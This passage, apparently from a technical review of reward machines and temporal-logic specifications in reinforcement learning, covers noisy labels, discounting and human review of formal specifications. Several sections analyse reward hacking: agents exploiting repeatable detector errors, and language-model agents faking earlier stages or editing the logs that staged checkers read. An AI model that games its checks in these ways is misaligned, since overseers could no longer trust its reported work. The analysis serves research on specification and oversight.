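Parac and colleagues remove that requirement with a method called Prob-IRM. The first version, in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024), stored its value estimates in tables. The October 2026 version uses neural networks, so it also handles continuous environments. Prob-IRM learns the reward machine from records of noisy episodes. A logic-learning program searches for a small machine that agrees with most of the records, and it can ignore a record that would make the machine more complicated.

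While it acts, the agent keeps a belief, which is a probability for each machine state. It updates this belief in three stages.

First, the agent uses Bayes' rule to turn each sensor reading into a probability. Suppose two of the office's 108 squares have a coffee machine, and the coffee sensor is right 99 percent of the time on every square. If the agent stood once on each square, the sensor would fire correctly about 2 × 0.99 = 1.98 times and falsely about 106 × 0.01 = 1.06 times. When the sensor fires, the probability of coffee is 1.98 / 3.04, or 0.65. When it stays silent, the probability is about 0.0002.

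Second, the agent calculates the probability P(L) of each label L by multiplying the probabilities of the propositions. If coffee has probability 0.65 and office has probability 0.0001, the label {coffee} has probability 0.65 × 0.9999.

Third, it moves its belief along the arrows of the machine. Writing b(u) for the old belief in state u and b′(u′) for the new belief in state u′,

b′(u′) = Σ P(L) × b(u),

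where the sum runs over every pair of a state u and a label L for which the arrow leads to u′. An agent that was almost certain of being in u₀ before the sensor fired now has a belief of 0.65 in u₁ and 0.35 in u₀. The policy receives these numbers as input, so it can learn to behave differently when it is unsure.

Parac and colleagues acknowledge that this update shares the weakness of the mining robot. They calculate what happens if the agent stays on the same square and the sensor keeps firing:

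| Event | Belief in u₀ (no coffee) | Belief in u₁ (has coffee) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.9998 | 0.0002 |
| Sensor fires | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Agent stays, sensor fires again | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Agent stays, sensor fires a third time | 0.04 | 0.96 |

The 0.88 figure can be too high or too low, depending on the sensor's errors. If the sensor makes the same mistake every time on a given square, the second reading adds nothing and the correct figure is still 0.65. If its errors are independent from step to step, Bayes' rule gives 0.995 after two readings in a row. The update gives neither figure because it treats each reading as a new chance for coffee to appear.

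### How well Prob-IRM copes with noise

Parac and colleagues tested the method on three tasks in the office grid and three in the "water world" of moving coloured balls. They compared it with three alternatives. One agent used the same belief update but was given a correct, handcrafted machine. A second learned its machine assuming that labels were perfect. A third had no machine and used a neural network with memory instead.

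They set the sensors to a "confidence" of 1.0, 0.9 or 0.8, meaning the probability that an event has really occurred when the sensor reports it. A confidence of 0.8 means far fewer errors than one in every five steps. On a map with two coffee machines among 108 squares, the sensor has that confidence if it gives a false alarm on only about 0.5 percent of the steps spent on other squares. These confidence values therefore can't be compared directly with Nodari and Cerutti's noise levels, which are error rates per step.

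Prob-IRM performed about as well as the handcrafted machine on most tasks, but took longer to train because it had to learn the machine first. On the hardest office task, visiting four places in order, it did worse at a confidence of 0.8, mainly because of one difficult set of maps. The learner that assumed perfect labels did much worse with noise on every task it could solve without noise. The network with memory failed on all the office tasks.

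In the main experiments, only the sensor for the first event in the task was noisy, or the coffee and mail sensors in the task that needs both in any order. Three further tests were harder:

- When the coffee, office and decoration sensors were all noisy, Prob-IRM did better than the handcrafted machine. False readings gradually moved the handcrafted machine's belief towards the accepting state, and the program ends an episode once at least half of the belief is in the accepting and rejecting states. The machine that Prob-IRM had learned let this belief build up more slowly.
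- With a confidence of 0.8, agents did well on sequences of up to three places, began to struggle with four and did much worse with five. Episodes without a detection error become exponentially rarer as the task gets longer, which leaves the learner with few clean records.
- The researchers also replaced the simulated sensors with trained classifiers. They report F1 scores, a measure of accuracy that counts both missed events and false alarms, with 1 as the maximum. The average score was 0.94 for coffee but only 0.72 for the office and 0.59 for decorations. Both the handcrafted machine and Prob-IRM ended up with suboptimal performance.

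The handcrafted machine translated the task correctly but still had trouble in the first of these tests, so a machine that is right for perfect labels isn't necessarily the best one when labels are noisy.

### Why random noise understates the problem

Small error rates add up if the agent can wait. Suppose the coffee detector has an independent 1 percent chance of a false alarm at every step. The probability of at least one false alarm in 100 steps is

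1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

An agent that does nothing for 100 steps thus has a 63 percent chance of moving the machine to u₁ without going near the coffee. Tracking a belief over the machine's states reduces this error but doesn't eliminate it. With the 99 percent sensor described above, a reading on an empty square gives coffee an average probability of 0.01 × 0.65 + 0.99 × 0.0002, or about 0.0067. After 100 steps, the average belief that the agent still has no coffee has fallen to 0.9933¹⁰⁰, or about 0.51, even though it has collected none.

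Waiting takes time, however, and discounting makes it unattractive. Suppose the agent starts beside the office. It can make the round trip to the coffee machine in ten steps, which is worth 0.95⁹, or 0.63. Or it can stay where it is until a false alarm occurs and then step into the office. That is worth

0.01 × (0.95 + 0.99 × 0.95² + 0.99² × 0.95³ + …) = 0.0095 / (1 − 0.9405) ≈ 0.16.

At this rate, random detection errors give the agent an incentive to skip the real task only if the task takes more than 36 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, which penalizes delay less, the threshold is 70 steps.

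Now suppose the detector is correct everywhere except on one square, where a brown doormat always sets it off. One square in 108 is an error rate of 0.9 percent, slightly lower than before. If a trip by way of the doormat takes eight steps, the agent earns 0.95⁷, or 0.70, which is more than it earns on the intended trip.

| Behaviour | Discounted reward |
|---|---|
| Fetching real coffee (ten steps) | 0.63 |
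| Waiting for a random false alarm | 0.16 |
| Visiting the doormat (eight steps) | 0.70 |

The two detectors are almost equally accurate on average, but only the second makes cheating the best policy. An agent that learns by trial and error will find the doormat just as it finds the coffee machine, because both produce the same label. Average accuracy is a poor guide to how well a detector will work during training, because the agent changes which squares it visits and can end up spending all its time on those where the detector is wrong.

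Extra automaton states help with random detection errors but not with repeatable ones. A designer could add a state so that the machine accepts coffee only after two positive readings in a row. At a false alarm rate of 1 percent, an agent that waits for 100 steps would then have about a 1 percent chance of being wrongly credited with coffee, down from 63 percent. On the doormat, where the false reading repeats, the agent only has to stand still for one more step.

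### Did anyone test the methods against an agent that searches for errors?

None of these studies was designed to test whether agents learn to exploit wrong labels. Nodari and Cerutti trained their agents on correct labels. In both of their papers, Li and colleagues calculated rewards from correct labels, so a false label could not increase an agent's reward.

In *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nodari (2023) studied an outside attacker who tampers with a trained agent's labels to make it fail. He targeted the labels because the designer fixes the machine's structure before training and the reward no longer matters afterward. Some of his attacks target particular events or arrows between the machine's states at chosen times, which is a more demanding test than random noise. But an attacker trying to make the agent fail looks for different errors from those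 an agent would exploit to increase its reward.

Prob-IRM comes closer, because its agents do get paid according to their own beliefs. With a reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure, the reward for a single step is

(increase in belief in u_A) − (increase in belief in u_R).

These increases add up over an episode. Without discounting, the agent's total reward is therefore its final belief in success minus its final belief in failure, apart from any small initial belief in either. The agent can raise this total by finishing the task or by producing readings that suggest it has.

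An agent had little to exploit in the simulated sensors, because their error rates were the same on every square. The test with trained classifiers was more realistic, since a classifier usually repeats its mistakes when it gets the same input. Parac and colleagues report learning curves for that test, but the curves don't show whether the agents performed poorly because they sought out misclassified squares or because the labels confused them.

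Prob-IRM also has a safeguard that many designers would lack. It assumes that at the end of each episode the agent learns for certain, for instance from a human supervisor, whether it reached the goal, failed or did neither. The program compares this outcome with the agent's final belief and learns a new machine if the average error since the last update is too high. If an episode ends because at least half of the belief is in the accepting state when the task is unfinished, the error is at least −ln 0.5, or 0.69. The default threshold is 0.6, so an agent that ended nearly every episode this way would trigger relearning.

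Relearning changes the machine but not the detectors. It can produce a machine that responds more cautiously to doubtful readings, but that machine still can't distinguish a doormat from a cup of coffee if both have the same label. A designer who has a reliable verdict on every episode could instead use that verdict as the final reward and use the detectors only to guide the agent during the episode.

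A direct test would be easy to run. Researchers could train one group of agents on labels from a detector with random errors, and another on labels from a detector whose errors are equally frequent but concentrated on a few squares. They would then score both groups using the true labels. If the second group's true score fell much further than the first's, the usual noise experiments would underestimate gaming.

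### Staged checks on language-model agents

A language model can serve as the detector. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o pictures of the traffic-light world and asked it for the colour of the agent's square. Its answers were nearly as useful for tracking the machine state as those of a network trained on correct labels. The comparison used 100 recorded episodes of an agent that moved at random, so it did not test GPT-4o on an agent that had learned to exploit its errors.

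The same problem arises when language models are the agents. In a long computer task, an agent might have to reproduce a software bug, fix it and then run the tests, with a program or another model checking each step. These checks depend on propositions such as "the agent has run the tests", and the agent may be able to make one true without doing the work.

The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (May 2026) includes a category called "sequence manipulation" for agents that fake the completion of earlier steps. In a reward machine, this means the agent produces a false label for an early stage and so gains access to the reward for a later one. This can happen even if every transition is correct and the machine enforces the right order, because the machine relies on the labels as evidence that each stage took place.

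*BenchShield* (September 2026) found reward hacking in 314 of 456 recorded runs (69 percent). Reward hacking by such agents can therefore be common, but the count doesn't show whether checking the work in stages changes how often it happens. Testing that would require running the same tasks with and without the stages.

Staged checks most closely resemble a reward machine when a separate program records each stage as it happens and counts the next one only after the previous one has passed. That program acts as the automaton, and the individual checks act as the labelling function. The resemblance is weaker if the checker looks only at the files left when the agent finishes. It then has to infer the order of events from those files, and an agent with permission to edit them can change the evidence.

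This kind of access is the largest difference from the office grid. The agent in the grid can influence its labels only by moving, whereas an agent working on a computer may be able to write to the log that a checker reads. If it can also edit the record of which stages have passed, it can change the machine state directly, without fooling any detector.

Adding stages makes it harder for an agent to skip the whole task, because it has to fake every stage. But an agent that does most of the work can still save effort by faking just one stage, and each extra stage adds another proposition it could try to fake. A designer who splits a task into ten stages therefore has to get ten definitions and ten detectors right.

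## Does maximising the reward maximise the chance of meeting the specification?

Even if the automaton is correct and every detector is accurate, the designer still has to assign rewards to the transitions and decide how to add them up over time. These choices can again make the reward differ from what the designer wants.

### How discounting rewards a gamble

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, which ends the episode, and nothing otherwise. The specification is F goal, so the designer wants the agent to have the highest possible probability of reaching the goal. One route takes ten steps and always succeeds. The agent can also jump, which takes one step, reaches the goal half the time and otherwise drops the agent into a pit it can't leave.

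With a discount factor of 0.9, the ten-step route has an expected return of 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, and the jump has an expected return of 0.5. The best policy under this reward is to jump, which satisfies the specification with probability 0.5, even though the ten-step route would satisfy it with probability 1.

Raising the discount factor to 0.95 fixes this case, because the route is now worth 0.63. But if the route takes fifteen steps, its value falls to 0.49 and the agent jumps again. Every discount factor below 1 has such a limit:

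| Discount factor | Longest certain route that beats the jump |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 steps |
| 0.95 | 14 steps |
| 0.99 | 69 steps |
| 0.999 | 693 steps |

A safer gamble has to save much less time to be worth taking. With a discount factor of 0.99, a jump that fails 1 percent of the time is worth more than any certain route of three or more steps. Discounting at 0.99 has the same effect on the best policy as a 1 percent chance, after every step, that the episode ends with no further reward. An agent that maximises discounted reward will therefore accept a real risk of failure to avoid delay.

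Choosing a discount factor extremely close to 1 is an obvious response, but it is hard in practice for two reasons given in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2025). Most algorithms that learn discounted values become less stable as the factor approaches 1, and the factor a task needs depends on the environment's dynamics, which the designer doesn't know.

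The problem also requires actions to have random outcomes. In the coffee task every move succeeds, so discounting only makes the agent complete the task as quickly as possible. If the floor were slippery, a short route past a decoration would risk failure, as the jump does.

Bacchiani's specification reward avoids the problem because the agent receives it only at the end of a fixed-length episode. Every successful run is then rewarded at the same step, so discounting reduces all of their rewards equally. But the agent gets no feedback until the end, and the deadline becomes part of the task. Potential-based shaping can supply earlier feedback, but it can't correct a reward that favours the jump.

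### Why no discounted reward machine is always faithful

In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) define an optimality-preserving translation as a computable procedure that takes the environment's states, actions, starting state and labels, together with a specification φ, and returns a new specification φ′, such as a reward machine with a discount factor. Whatever the transition probabilities are, every policy that is optimal under φ′ must also be optimal under φ. The procedure can't use these probabilities because in reinforcement learning they aren't known in advance.

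Optimality preservation is a weaker condition than Skalse and colleagues' unhackability, which compares all policies. Policies that are optimal for φ′ must also be optimal for the original specification, but φ′ may rank the other policies in any order. Even so, Alur and colleagues prove that some reachability specifications ("eventually reach the goal") and some safety specifications ("never do this") have no optimality-preserving translation into a discounted reward machine.

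The proof uses an environment with a single decision, which we can picture as a choice between two doors. In one version, the left door leads to the goal and the right door leads to a waiting room with no exit. A faithful reward must therefore give the left door a higher return, by some margin ε.

In another version, the left door has a small chance of failing permanently, and the waiting room has an exit to the goal that opens with a tiny probability at each step. An agent in the waiting room will eventually get out, so the right door now satisfies the specification with probability 1 and is the better choice. But discounting makes everything after some step t worth less than half of ε. If the exit opens rarely enough, the agent almost certainly spends the first t steps in the waiting room, as it did when there was no exit. The return from the right door therefore hardly changes, and the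 return from the left door is still higher.

The effect can be large. Suppose the reward is 1 for reaching the goal, the discount factor is 0.99 and the exit opens with probability 0.001 per step. The right door is worth

0.99 × 0.001 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.999) ≈ 0.09.

A left door that works only one time in ten is worth 0.10, so the agent chooses a 10 percent chance over certain success.

Because the translation has no access to the probabilities, it must produce the same reward for both versions of the environment. The argument holds for any number of machine states, and Alur and colleagues point out that it covers any reward computed from the history. A larger or better-designed automaton therefore can't solve the problem.

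Suppose the specification is never to break a vase, and the only reward is −1 for breaking it, which ends the episode. One policy has a 1 percent chance of breaking the vase on the first step and is safe forever after. Another has a 1 in 20,000 chance at every step, so over an endless run it is certain to break the vase eventually. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expected discounted reward is −0.01 for the first policy and about −0.005 for the second, so the agent chooses the second even though the first has a 99 percent chance of never breaking the vase.

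The theorem means that every discounted reward machine for such a task fails in at least one environment, though not necessarily in all. In any given finite environment, a high enough discount factor gives the ten-step route a higher expected return than the jump, but the designer can't calculate that factor without knowing the probabilities.

### Rewards taken directly from a Rabin automaton

Some tasks, such as patrolling a building, have no final step, so an automaton for them can't accept a run for reaching a final state. A Rabin automaton instead has one or more pairs of transition sets, each made up of a bad set and a good set. It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run takes bad transitions only finitely often and good transitions infinitely often.

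In 2014, Sadigh and colleagues proposed turning each pair into a reward function, with a penalty for bad transitions, a positive reward for good ones and zero for the rest. They claimed that if some policy satisfies the specification with certainty, then there is at least one pair for which every optimal policy also does, given a large enough penalty and discount factor. Hahn, Perez and colleagues disproved this with two counterexamples in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018).

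The first is a grid of four squares. The agent starts in one corner and can either rest or go. Going takes it to the other square in its row or the other square in its column, here with equal probability. The two squares next to the start have the labels g₀ and g₁, and entering the fourth breaks a rule. The specification is

(F G g₀ ∨ F G g₁) ∧ G ¬b,

which means that the agent eventually stays on g₀ forever or eventually stays on g₁ forever, and never enters the forbidden square b. This is easy to satisfy. The agent goes once and then rests wherever it lands.

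The Rabin automaton has one pair for g₀ and one for g₁, and each gives a separate reward function. Under the reward for g₀, resting on g₁ earns nothing. An agent that lands on g₁ therefore sets off again, and half the time it enters the forbidden square. The other half, it returns to the start for another try. Its chance x of ever settling on g₀ satisfies

x = 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 × x,

so x = 2/3. The reward for g₁ has the same flaw. Whichever pair the designer chooses, the agent fails a third of the time at a task that it could always complete.

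The second counterexample needs only one pair and no bad transitions. The specification requires infinitely many good transitions, however far apart, but the reward increases with how often they occur. A policy that takes a good transition every ten steps forever satisfies the specification with certainty and earns an average of 0.1 per step. Another policy has a 50 percent chance of taking a good transition at every step forever and a 50 percent chance of never taking one. It satisfies the specification with probability 0.5 but earns an expected average of 0.5 per step. Raising the discount factor doesn't help, because the second policy has the higher expected reward even when rewards are averaged over the long run.

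Hahn and colleagues repaired the method by changing the reward and using a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton. A Büchi automaton marks some transitions as good and none as bad, and accepts a run that takes good transitions infinitely often. "Limit-deterministic" means that the automaton may leave open a choice about how the run will succeed, but is deterministic after that choice. The agent makes the choice as an extra action. On the four-square grid, it can wait until it lands on g₁ before committing to stay there, so nobody has to choose between g₀ and g₁ before training.

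To stop the agent from preferring frequent good transitions to guaranteed ones, one construction adds a final state to the environment and makes reaching it the agent's objective. Each good transition leads there with probability 1 − ζ, where ζ is a number between 0 and 1. A run with n good transitions therefore reaches the final state with probability 1 − ζⁿ, and a run with infinitely many reaches it with probability 1, however rare they are.

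That leaves some credit for runs that fail. A run that takes twenty good transitions and then no more still has an 88 percent chance of reaching the final state if ζ is 0.9. The chance falls to 18 percent at 0.99 and 0.2 percent at 0.9999. Hahn and colleagues prove that the best policies are right whenever ζ is high enough, and that it is enough to have

(1 − ζ) × f < δ.

Here f is the largest expected number of good transitions that a policy takes before the run settles into its permanent pattern. The gap δ is the difference in satisfaction probability between the best policies and the next best. Alur and colleagues observe that both depend on the unknown transition probabilities, so people pick a large default value.

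If some policy satisfies the specification with certainty, any ζ works in theory. But in one experiment, a low ζ still misled the learner. The agent in a 41-state model chooses between two chains. One has good transitions along its whole length and none afterwards, while the other has none until its end, after which they continue forever. With a low ζ and 20,000 training episodes, Q-learning rated the two choices as equally good, and a policy that mixed them satisfied the specification with probability 0.5. That probability rose to 1 once ζ was high enough for the learner to tell the chains apart.

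### Average rewards and their conditions

Long-run average reward removes the effect of delay. For a reachability task, Alur and colleagues use a machine that gives a reward of 0 until the agent reaches the goal and 1 at every step afterwards. A successful run averages 1 however long it takes to reach the goal, and an unsuccessful run averages 0, so the expected average equals the probability of satisfying the specification. The ten-step route scores 1 and the jump scores 0.5. For a safety task, the machine gives a reward of 1 at every step until a violation and 0 afterwards.

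This simple construction doesn't extend to every specification. Alur and colleagues prove that no reward machine that reads only labels works in all environments for "b happens infinitely often". If b happens forever but extremely rarely, a finite machine gives almost the same average reward as if b had stopped. An agent may give up guaranteed but rare visits to b for a likely chance of frequent ones. They left open whether a machine tailored to the environment's states and actions could do better.

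Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, proved that maximising the reward can maximise the chance of meeting the specification. Their method translates any specification that a Rabin automaton can express, including all of linear temporal logic, into a reward machine. It finds sets of states in which the agent can stay forever while satisfying the specification, and prescribes one action for each state in the set. The machine gives a reward of 1 per step while the agent follows the prescribed actions.

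Those prescriptions stop the agent from collecting the full reward without meeting the specification. Suppose the agent must visit the office infinitely often, and the set consists of the office and the corridor outside. If the machine rewarded the agent just for being in the set, the agent could stand in the corridor forever and collect the full reward. With the prescribed actions, it has to keep walking into the office.

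The proof also gives a guarantee about policies that aren't optimal. For every policy π,

average reward of π ≤ satisfaction probability of π,

and the highest achievable values of the two are equal. A policy within 0.01 of the best average reward is therefore within 0.01 of the best satisfaction probability. No policy can raise its average reward above its real chance of meeting the specification, which is the protection that someone worried about gaming would want at this step.

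The machine's memory is essential. Le and colleagues give the example of a car that must visit a petrol station exactly once. After its visit, the car idles in the same place and takes the same action as a car that never went. A scalar reward that depends only on the current state and action therefore gives both cars the same long-run average, even if the designer knows every probability. A machine with three states, for no visits, one visit and more than one, can distinguish the two cases.

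The result has several conditions:

- The environment must have finitely many states and actions, and the agent must be able to observe the state fully.
- The machine must read the environment's states and the agent's actions, not only the labels.
- If the designer doesn't know which transitions are possible, the machine has to record every transition seen so far, and its size becomes exponential.
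- The agent learns an optimal policy only in the limit, with no bound on how long this takes.

The third condition makes the machine harder to read. A grid with 108 squares, four moves and a two-state automaton has 216 × 4 × 216 = 186,624 conceivable transitions, and the construction has a separate machine state for every set of them. A computer can store the current set as a list, but nobody could review the machine as a diagram. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, even without knowing how likely they are, the machine needs at most one more state than the original automaton.

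The learning method still uses discounting, but it solves a series of problems with increasing discount factors, 1 − 1/k for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. In the ten-step example, the certain route beats the jump once k reaches 14. Every finite environment has such a threshold, but the learner has no way to determine when k has passed it. Part of the difficulty comes from the specifications themselves. Alur and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy for every safety task after a number of errors fixed in advance. For example, a perfectly safe corridor and one with a tiny risk at every step can look identical throughout any fixed number of trials.

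Later work gives up some generality for methods that people can run. Kazemi and colleagues translate specifications into average rewards for agents that learn in one uninterrupted run, and in their tests this works where earlier methods fail. But their method covers only specifications that no finite stretch of behaviour can violate, which excludes "never break a decoration". Their main setting also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which is false if a broken decoration stays broken.

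Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, don't use rewards. Their algorithm estimates the transition probabilities and computes a policy that maximises the chance of reaching the goal. In each stage k, it assumes no possible transition has a probability below 1/2ᵏ, and aims to be within 1/2ᵏ of the best policy. With probability 1, there is a stage after which every policy it produces is exactly optimal. That stage depends on unknown properties of the environment, so users can't be sure they have reached it, although optimal policies appeared quickly on standard benchmarks.

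### Is the agent gaming the specification?

An agent that takes the jump is gaming its reward by the definition used here. The discounted reward and the satisfaction probability are a hackable pair in Skalse and colleagues' sense, because they rank the jump and the ten-step route in opposite orders.

But the agent is optimising a faulty translation of the formula into reward, not exploiting a loophole in the formula or the automaton. Its policy is poor when judged by F goal. Describing the failure this way is more useful because it identifies what needs repair. Changing how reward is assigned will stop the agent from jumping, but adding states, tightening guards or improving detectors won't. In the interruption environment, by contrast, the formula itself is at fault when a designer forgets to forbid the button.

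Comparing the return and the satisfaction probability with their best possible values separates these cases:

| Return under the reward | Satisfaction probability | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Below the best | Below the best | Learning, though the translation may be faulty too |
| Best possible | Below the best | The translation into rewards |
| Best possible | Best possible, but the designer objects | The formula or its propositions |

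Bacchiani's audit attributes every unsatisfied formula to a failure of learning. This is reasonable for a specification reward, but under an ordinary discounted reward it would wrongly attribute a well-trained agent's jump to poor learning.

Whether the jump is the right choice also depends on why the designer chose the discount factor. If the factor reflects a real preference for speed, the jump may be right, and the specification F goal leaves out something the designer cares about. But designers often use a discount factor to keep the total reward finite and help algorithms converge, in which case it doesn't reflect how much risk they would accept to save a step.

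This fault is almost impossible to find from the automaton alone. The diagram for F goal has two states and a reward of 1, and it is the same whether the discount factor is 0.9 or 0.999. A reader who knows the discount factor still needs the length of each route and its chance of failure. The value of ζ is just as hard to judge. The fault in the four-square grid is easier to see if the diagram includes the rewards, because staying on g₁ gives no reward even though it satisfies the specification.

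Checking which runs an automaton accepts isn't enough to show that maximising its reward maximises the chance of meeting the specification. *Alternating Good-for-MDP Automata* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2022) gives an automaton that accepts every infinite sequence of its two labels, so testing it on complete sequences would reveal no problem. In the paper's example environment, the specification is certain to hold, but the automaton has no chance of accepting when run alongside the environment, because it has to make guesses that depend on future events.

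Test runs are more revealing, because people can check a trained policy against a logical specification independently of the reward, which Alur and colleagues count as an advantage of such specifications. In 100 test runs, the jumping agent would fail about 50 times. That alone doesn't prove that the reward is faulty, since in the interruption environment even the best agent that left the button alone had only a 0.5 probability of satisfying the specification. The reviewer also needs to know the best achievable probability. Software can calculate it for a small environment with known transition probabilities, as Hahn and colleagues did to confirm their results, but designers often use reinforcement learning because they don't know those probabilities.

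## Can people find errors by reading a formal specification?

The weak claim for reward machines is that people can find a designer's mistakes more easily in an automaton than in a scalar reward. It assumes that a reviewer can read a formal specification and notice its errors. Researchers often assert this but rarely test it. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) searched a database for papers from 2012 to 2022 that connected temporal logic with interpretability, explainability or transparency, and found 25 that claimed people can interpret formal specifications. Three of the 25 cited social science in support, and none had tested the claim on anyone outside the research team.

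### Judging whether a robot will always win

Siu and colleagues then ran such a test with 62 adults. Most were volunteers from the general public, and the researchers also emailed formal methods groups to recruit experts. Thirteen participants rated themselves as familiar with formal methods. The researchers paid for each correct answer and gave a bonus for the top score.

The setting was capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home, avoiding any red players, who never moved. Each question showed a starting position and a specification of the blue team's plans in signal temporal logic, which adds numbers and time windows to the operators F and G. For example, F[0,20](x ≥ 6) means that the robot's x-coordinate is at least 6 at some step from 0 to 20. Participants chose one of three answers:

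- The specification is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins.
- It is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid, because some plan satisfies it and still fails to win.

Suppose the flag is at (6, 6), and the specification requires the robot to reach some square with x ≥ 6 and y ≥ 6 by step 20 and to be home by step 40. The robot can satisfy this by fetching the flag and returning, but also by walking to (7, 7) and going home without touching the flag. The third answer is therefore correct.

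Participants each judged 30 specifications and got an average of 13.6 right (45 percent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points). Guessing at random among three answers would give 33 percent. However, half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50 percent.

The researchers showed the specifications in three formats: the raw formula, indented English text that spelled out every symbol, and a decision tree. Participants tended to prefer the text, but accuracy did not differ significantly between formats. With 1,860 answers, a large difference would probably have shown up. The text contained no unfamiliar symbols, so they can't be the main problem.

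Participants usually judged valid specifications correctly, but they usually misjudged those that allowed a loss, which are the ones a reviewer most needs to catch. Both effects were large. Siu and colleagues suggest that people look for one winning plan and stop when they find it. In the example above, the plan that fetches the flag comes to mind first, and nothing in it reveals the error.

This habit is a serious weakness in someone who reviews rewards, because a reinforcement learning agent tries many behaviours and keeps those that earn the most, including ones the reviewer never considered.

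Participants' confidence was also a poor guide to whether they were right. They were slightly more confident when they were right, but by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The 13 people who knew formal methods were highly confident whether they were right or wrong. Familiarity with formal methods was only weakly correlated with higher scores (rank correlation 0.28). Siu told MIT News (2023) that researchers confuse a specification's precise meaning with people's ability to interpret it. He also said that the rule sets were no longer than a paragraph of text, much shorter than those of any real system.

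Other experiments provide some evidence for the tendency to approve. Siu and colleagues report that Vinter found a similar bias in the 1990s among computer scientists trained in Z, another specification language. They also reanalysed data from a survey that asked people whether a single run satisfied a formula. Correct answers significantly outnumbered wrong ones in all but one comparison, which involved runs that violated the formula.

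### Making reviewers show their work

One natural remedy for people stopping at the first winning plan is to make them look for a losing one. *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 55 participants in a similar game. The blue robot had to reach a goal within 30 steps and never come within one square of a red player. Each participant judged ten specifications as valid or invalid, so guessing would give 50 percent accuracy.

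The control group only had to answer "valid" or "invalid". The other two groups used active learning, in which students work with the material instead of only reading it. They had to draw three runs that satisfied the specification and won before answering "valid", or one that satisfied it and lost before answering "invalid". For one of these groups, software checked whether each run satisfied the specification.

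| Group | Participants | Gave up | Average time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 17 | 4 | 20 minutes | 62% |
| Drew runs, no feedback | 18 | 3 | 36 minutes | 66% |
| Drew runs, with feedback | 16 | 1 | 40 minutes | 67% |

(Four more participants talked through their reasoning aloud, and the researchers analysed them separately.)

People who drew runs took about twice as long, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. All three groups did better than chance, with an overall accuracy of 65 percent. If people either knew an answer or flipped a coin, that score means they knew 30 percent of the answers and guessed the rest. The accuracy figures leave out participants who gave up, some of whom spent less than a minute on each question. A real review team may include such people and count their approvals.

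The runs that people drew show why the remedy did so little. In the group without feedback, 34 percent of the runs broke the specification they were supposed to satisfy. When a specification was invalid, people who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn runs that obeyed it than people who correctly rejected it. This is probably because an invalid specification can still allow many winning plans, so a careful person can draw three of them and approve it. People needed only one losing run to reject it, but that run often broke the specification, so some of the correct rejections in the group without feedback relied on runs that were not evidence against the specification.

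A better rule would be to try seriously to find a losing run before approving a specification. One participant came up with this independently, imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught, then checking whether it could also run out of time. Hurley and colleagues suggest testing people who look for such cases in their jobs, including lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants.

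The bias towards approval did not clearly recur in this study, where people's accuracy did not differ significantly between valid and invalid specifications. The study collected only about a quarter as many answers as the first and offered one way to call a specification invalid instead of two, so the results don't necessarily contradict each other. Still, the bias is less certain than the low accuracy, which appeared in both studies.

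### Two ways to misread a formula

Both studies measured whether people could work out what a specification allows. To do that, people must first understand what the formula means. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began studying this understanding after two of them attended a talk on robot planning. The speaker made a mistake while introducing linear temporal logic, the standard logic with F and G, and nobody in the audience noticed.

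They first questioned 90 students to collect likely mistakes, then surveyed 57 students from a logic course, 29 researchers who had used the logic, and 11 more students who explained their reasoning aloud. The questions covered two further operators, X and U. The formula X p means that p holds at the next step. The formula p U q ("p until q") means that q holds at some step and p holds at every step before it.

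When the participants translated formulas into English, the first student group got 23 percent of the answers wrong, the researchers 15 percent, and the students who talked aloud 24 percent. Writing formulas from English descriptions was harder, with error rates of 47, 28 and 47 percent, respectively.

**A missing "always".** Without a temporal operator, a formula applies only to the first step. The formula

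red → X X X red

means that if a light is red at the first step, it is also red three steps later. It has no bearing on a light that turns red at step two. Many participants read it as a rule for every step, as if it began with G. They made the reverse mistake when writing, by leaving out a G that the rule needed, and this was the most common writing error in all three groups.

In the coffee task, the same slip turns the specification into

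F(coffee ∧ F office) ∧ ¬decoration.

Without "always", the last clause forbids a decoration only at the first step. An agent that starts on an empty square satisfies the clause before moving, and can then take the ten-step route across a decoration and collect the full reward. A reviewer who mentally adds the missing word will see the rule the designer intended and approve the faulty specification.

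**"Exactly once".** Greenman and several new collaborators ran further surveys with a focus on finite runs, which suit reward machines because most of their tasks end. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, asked people to write a formula for "Red is on exactly once". Fourteen people answered with

F(red ∧ X G ¬red),

which means that at some step the light is red and it is never red afterwards. Now consider a light that is red, off, red and off. At the third step it is red and it never turns red again, so the formula is true even though the light was red twice. The formula describes the last red step correctly but puts no restriction on what comes before it.

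Suppose a designer uses this formula to make a robot visit the coffee machine exactly once, because each visit wastes a paper cup. A robot that visits five times and then stops also satisfies the formula. If extra visits earn reward elsewhere in the automaton, the robot will make them. Four of the 14 people appear to have been researchers at a symposium on finite-run logics. Each of the 24 researchers in that survey saw only two of the five writing questions, so only about ten would have seen this one.

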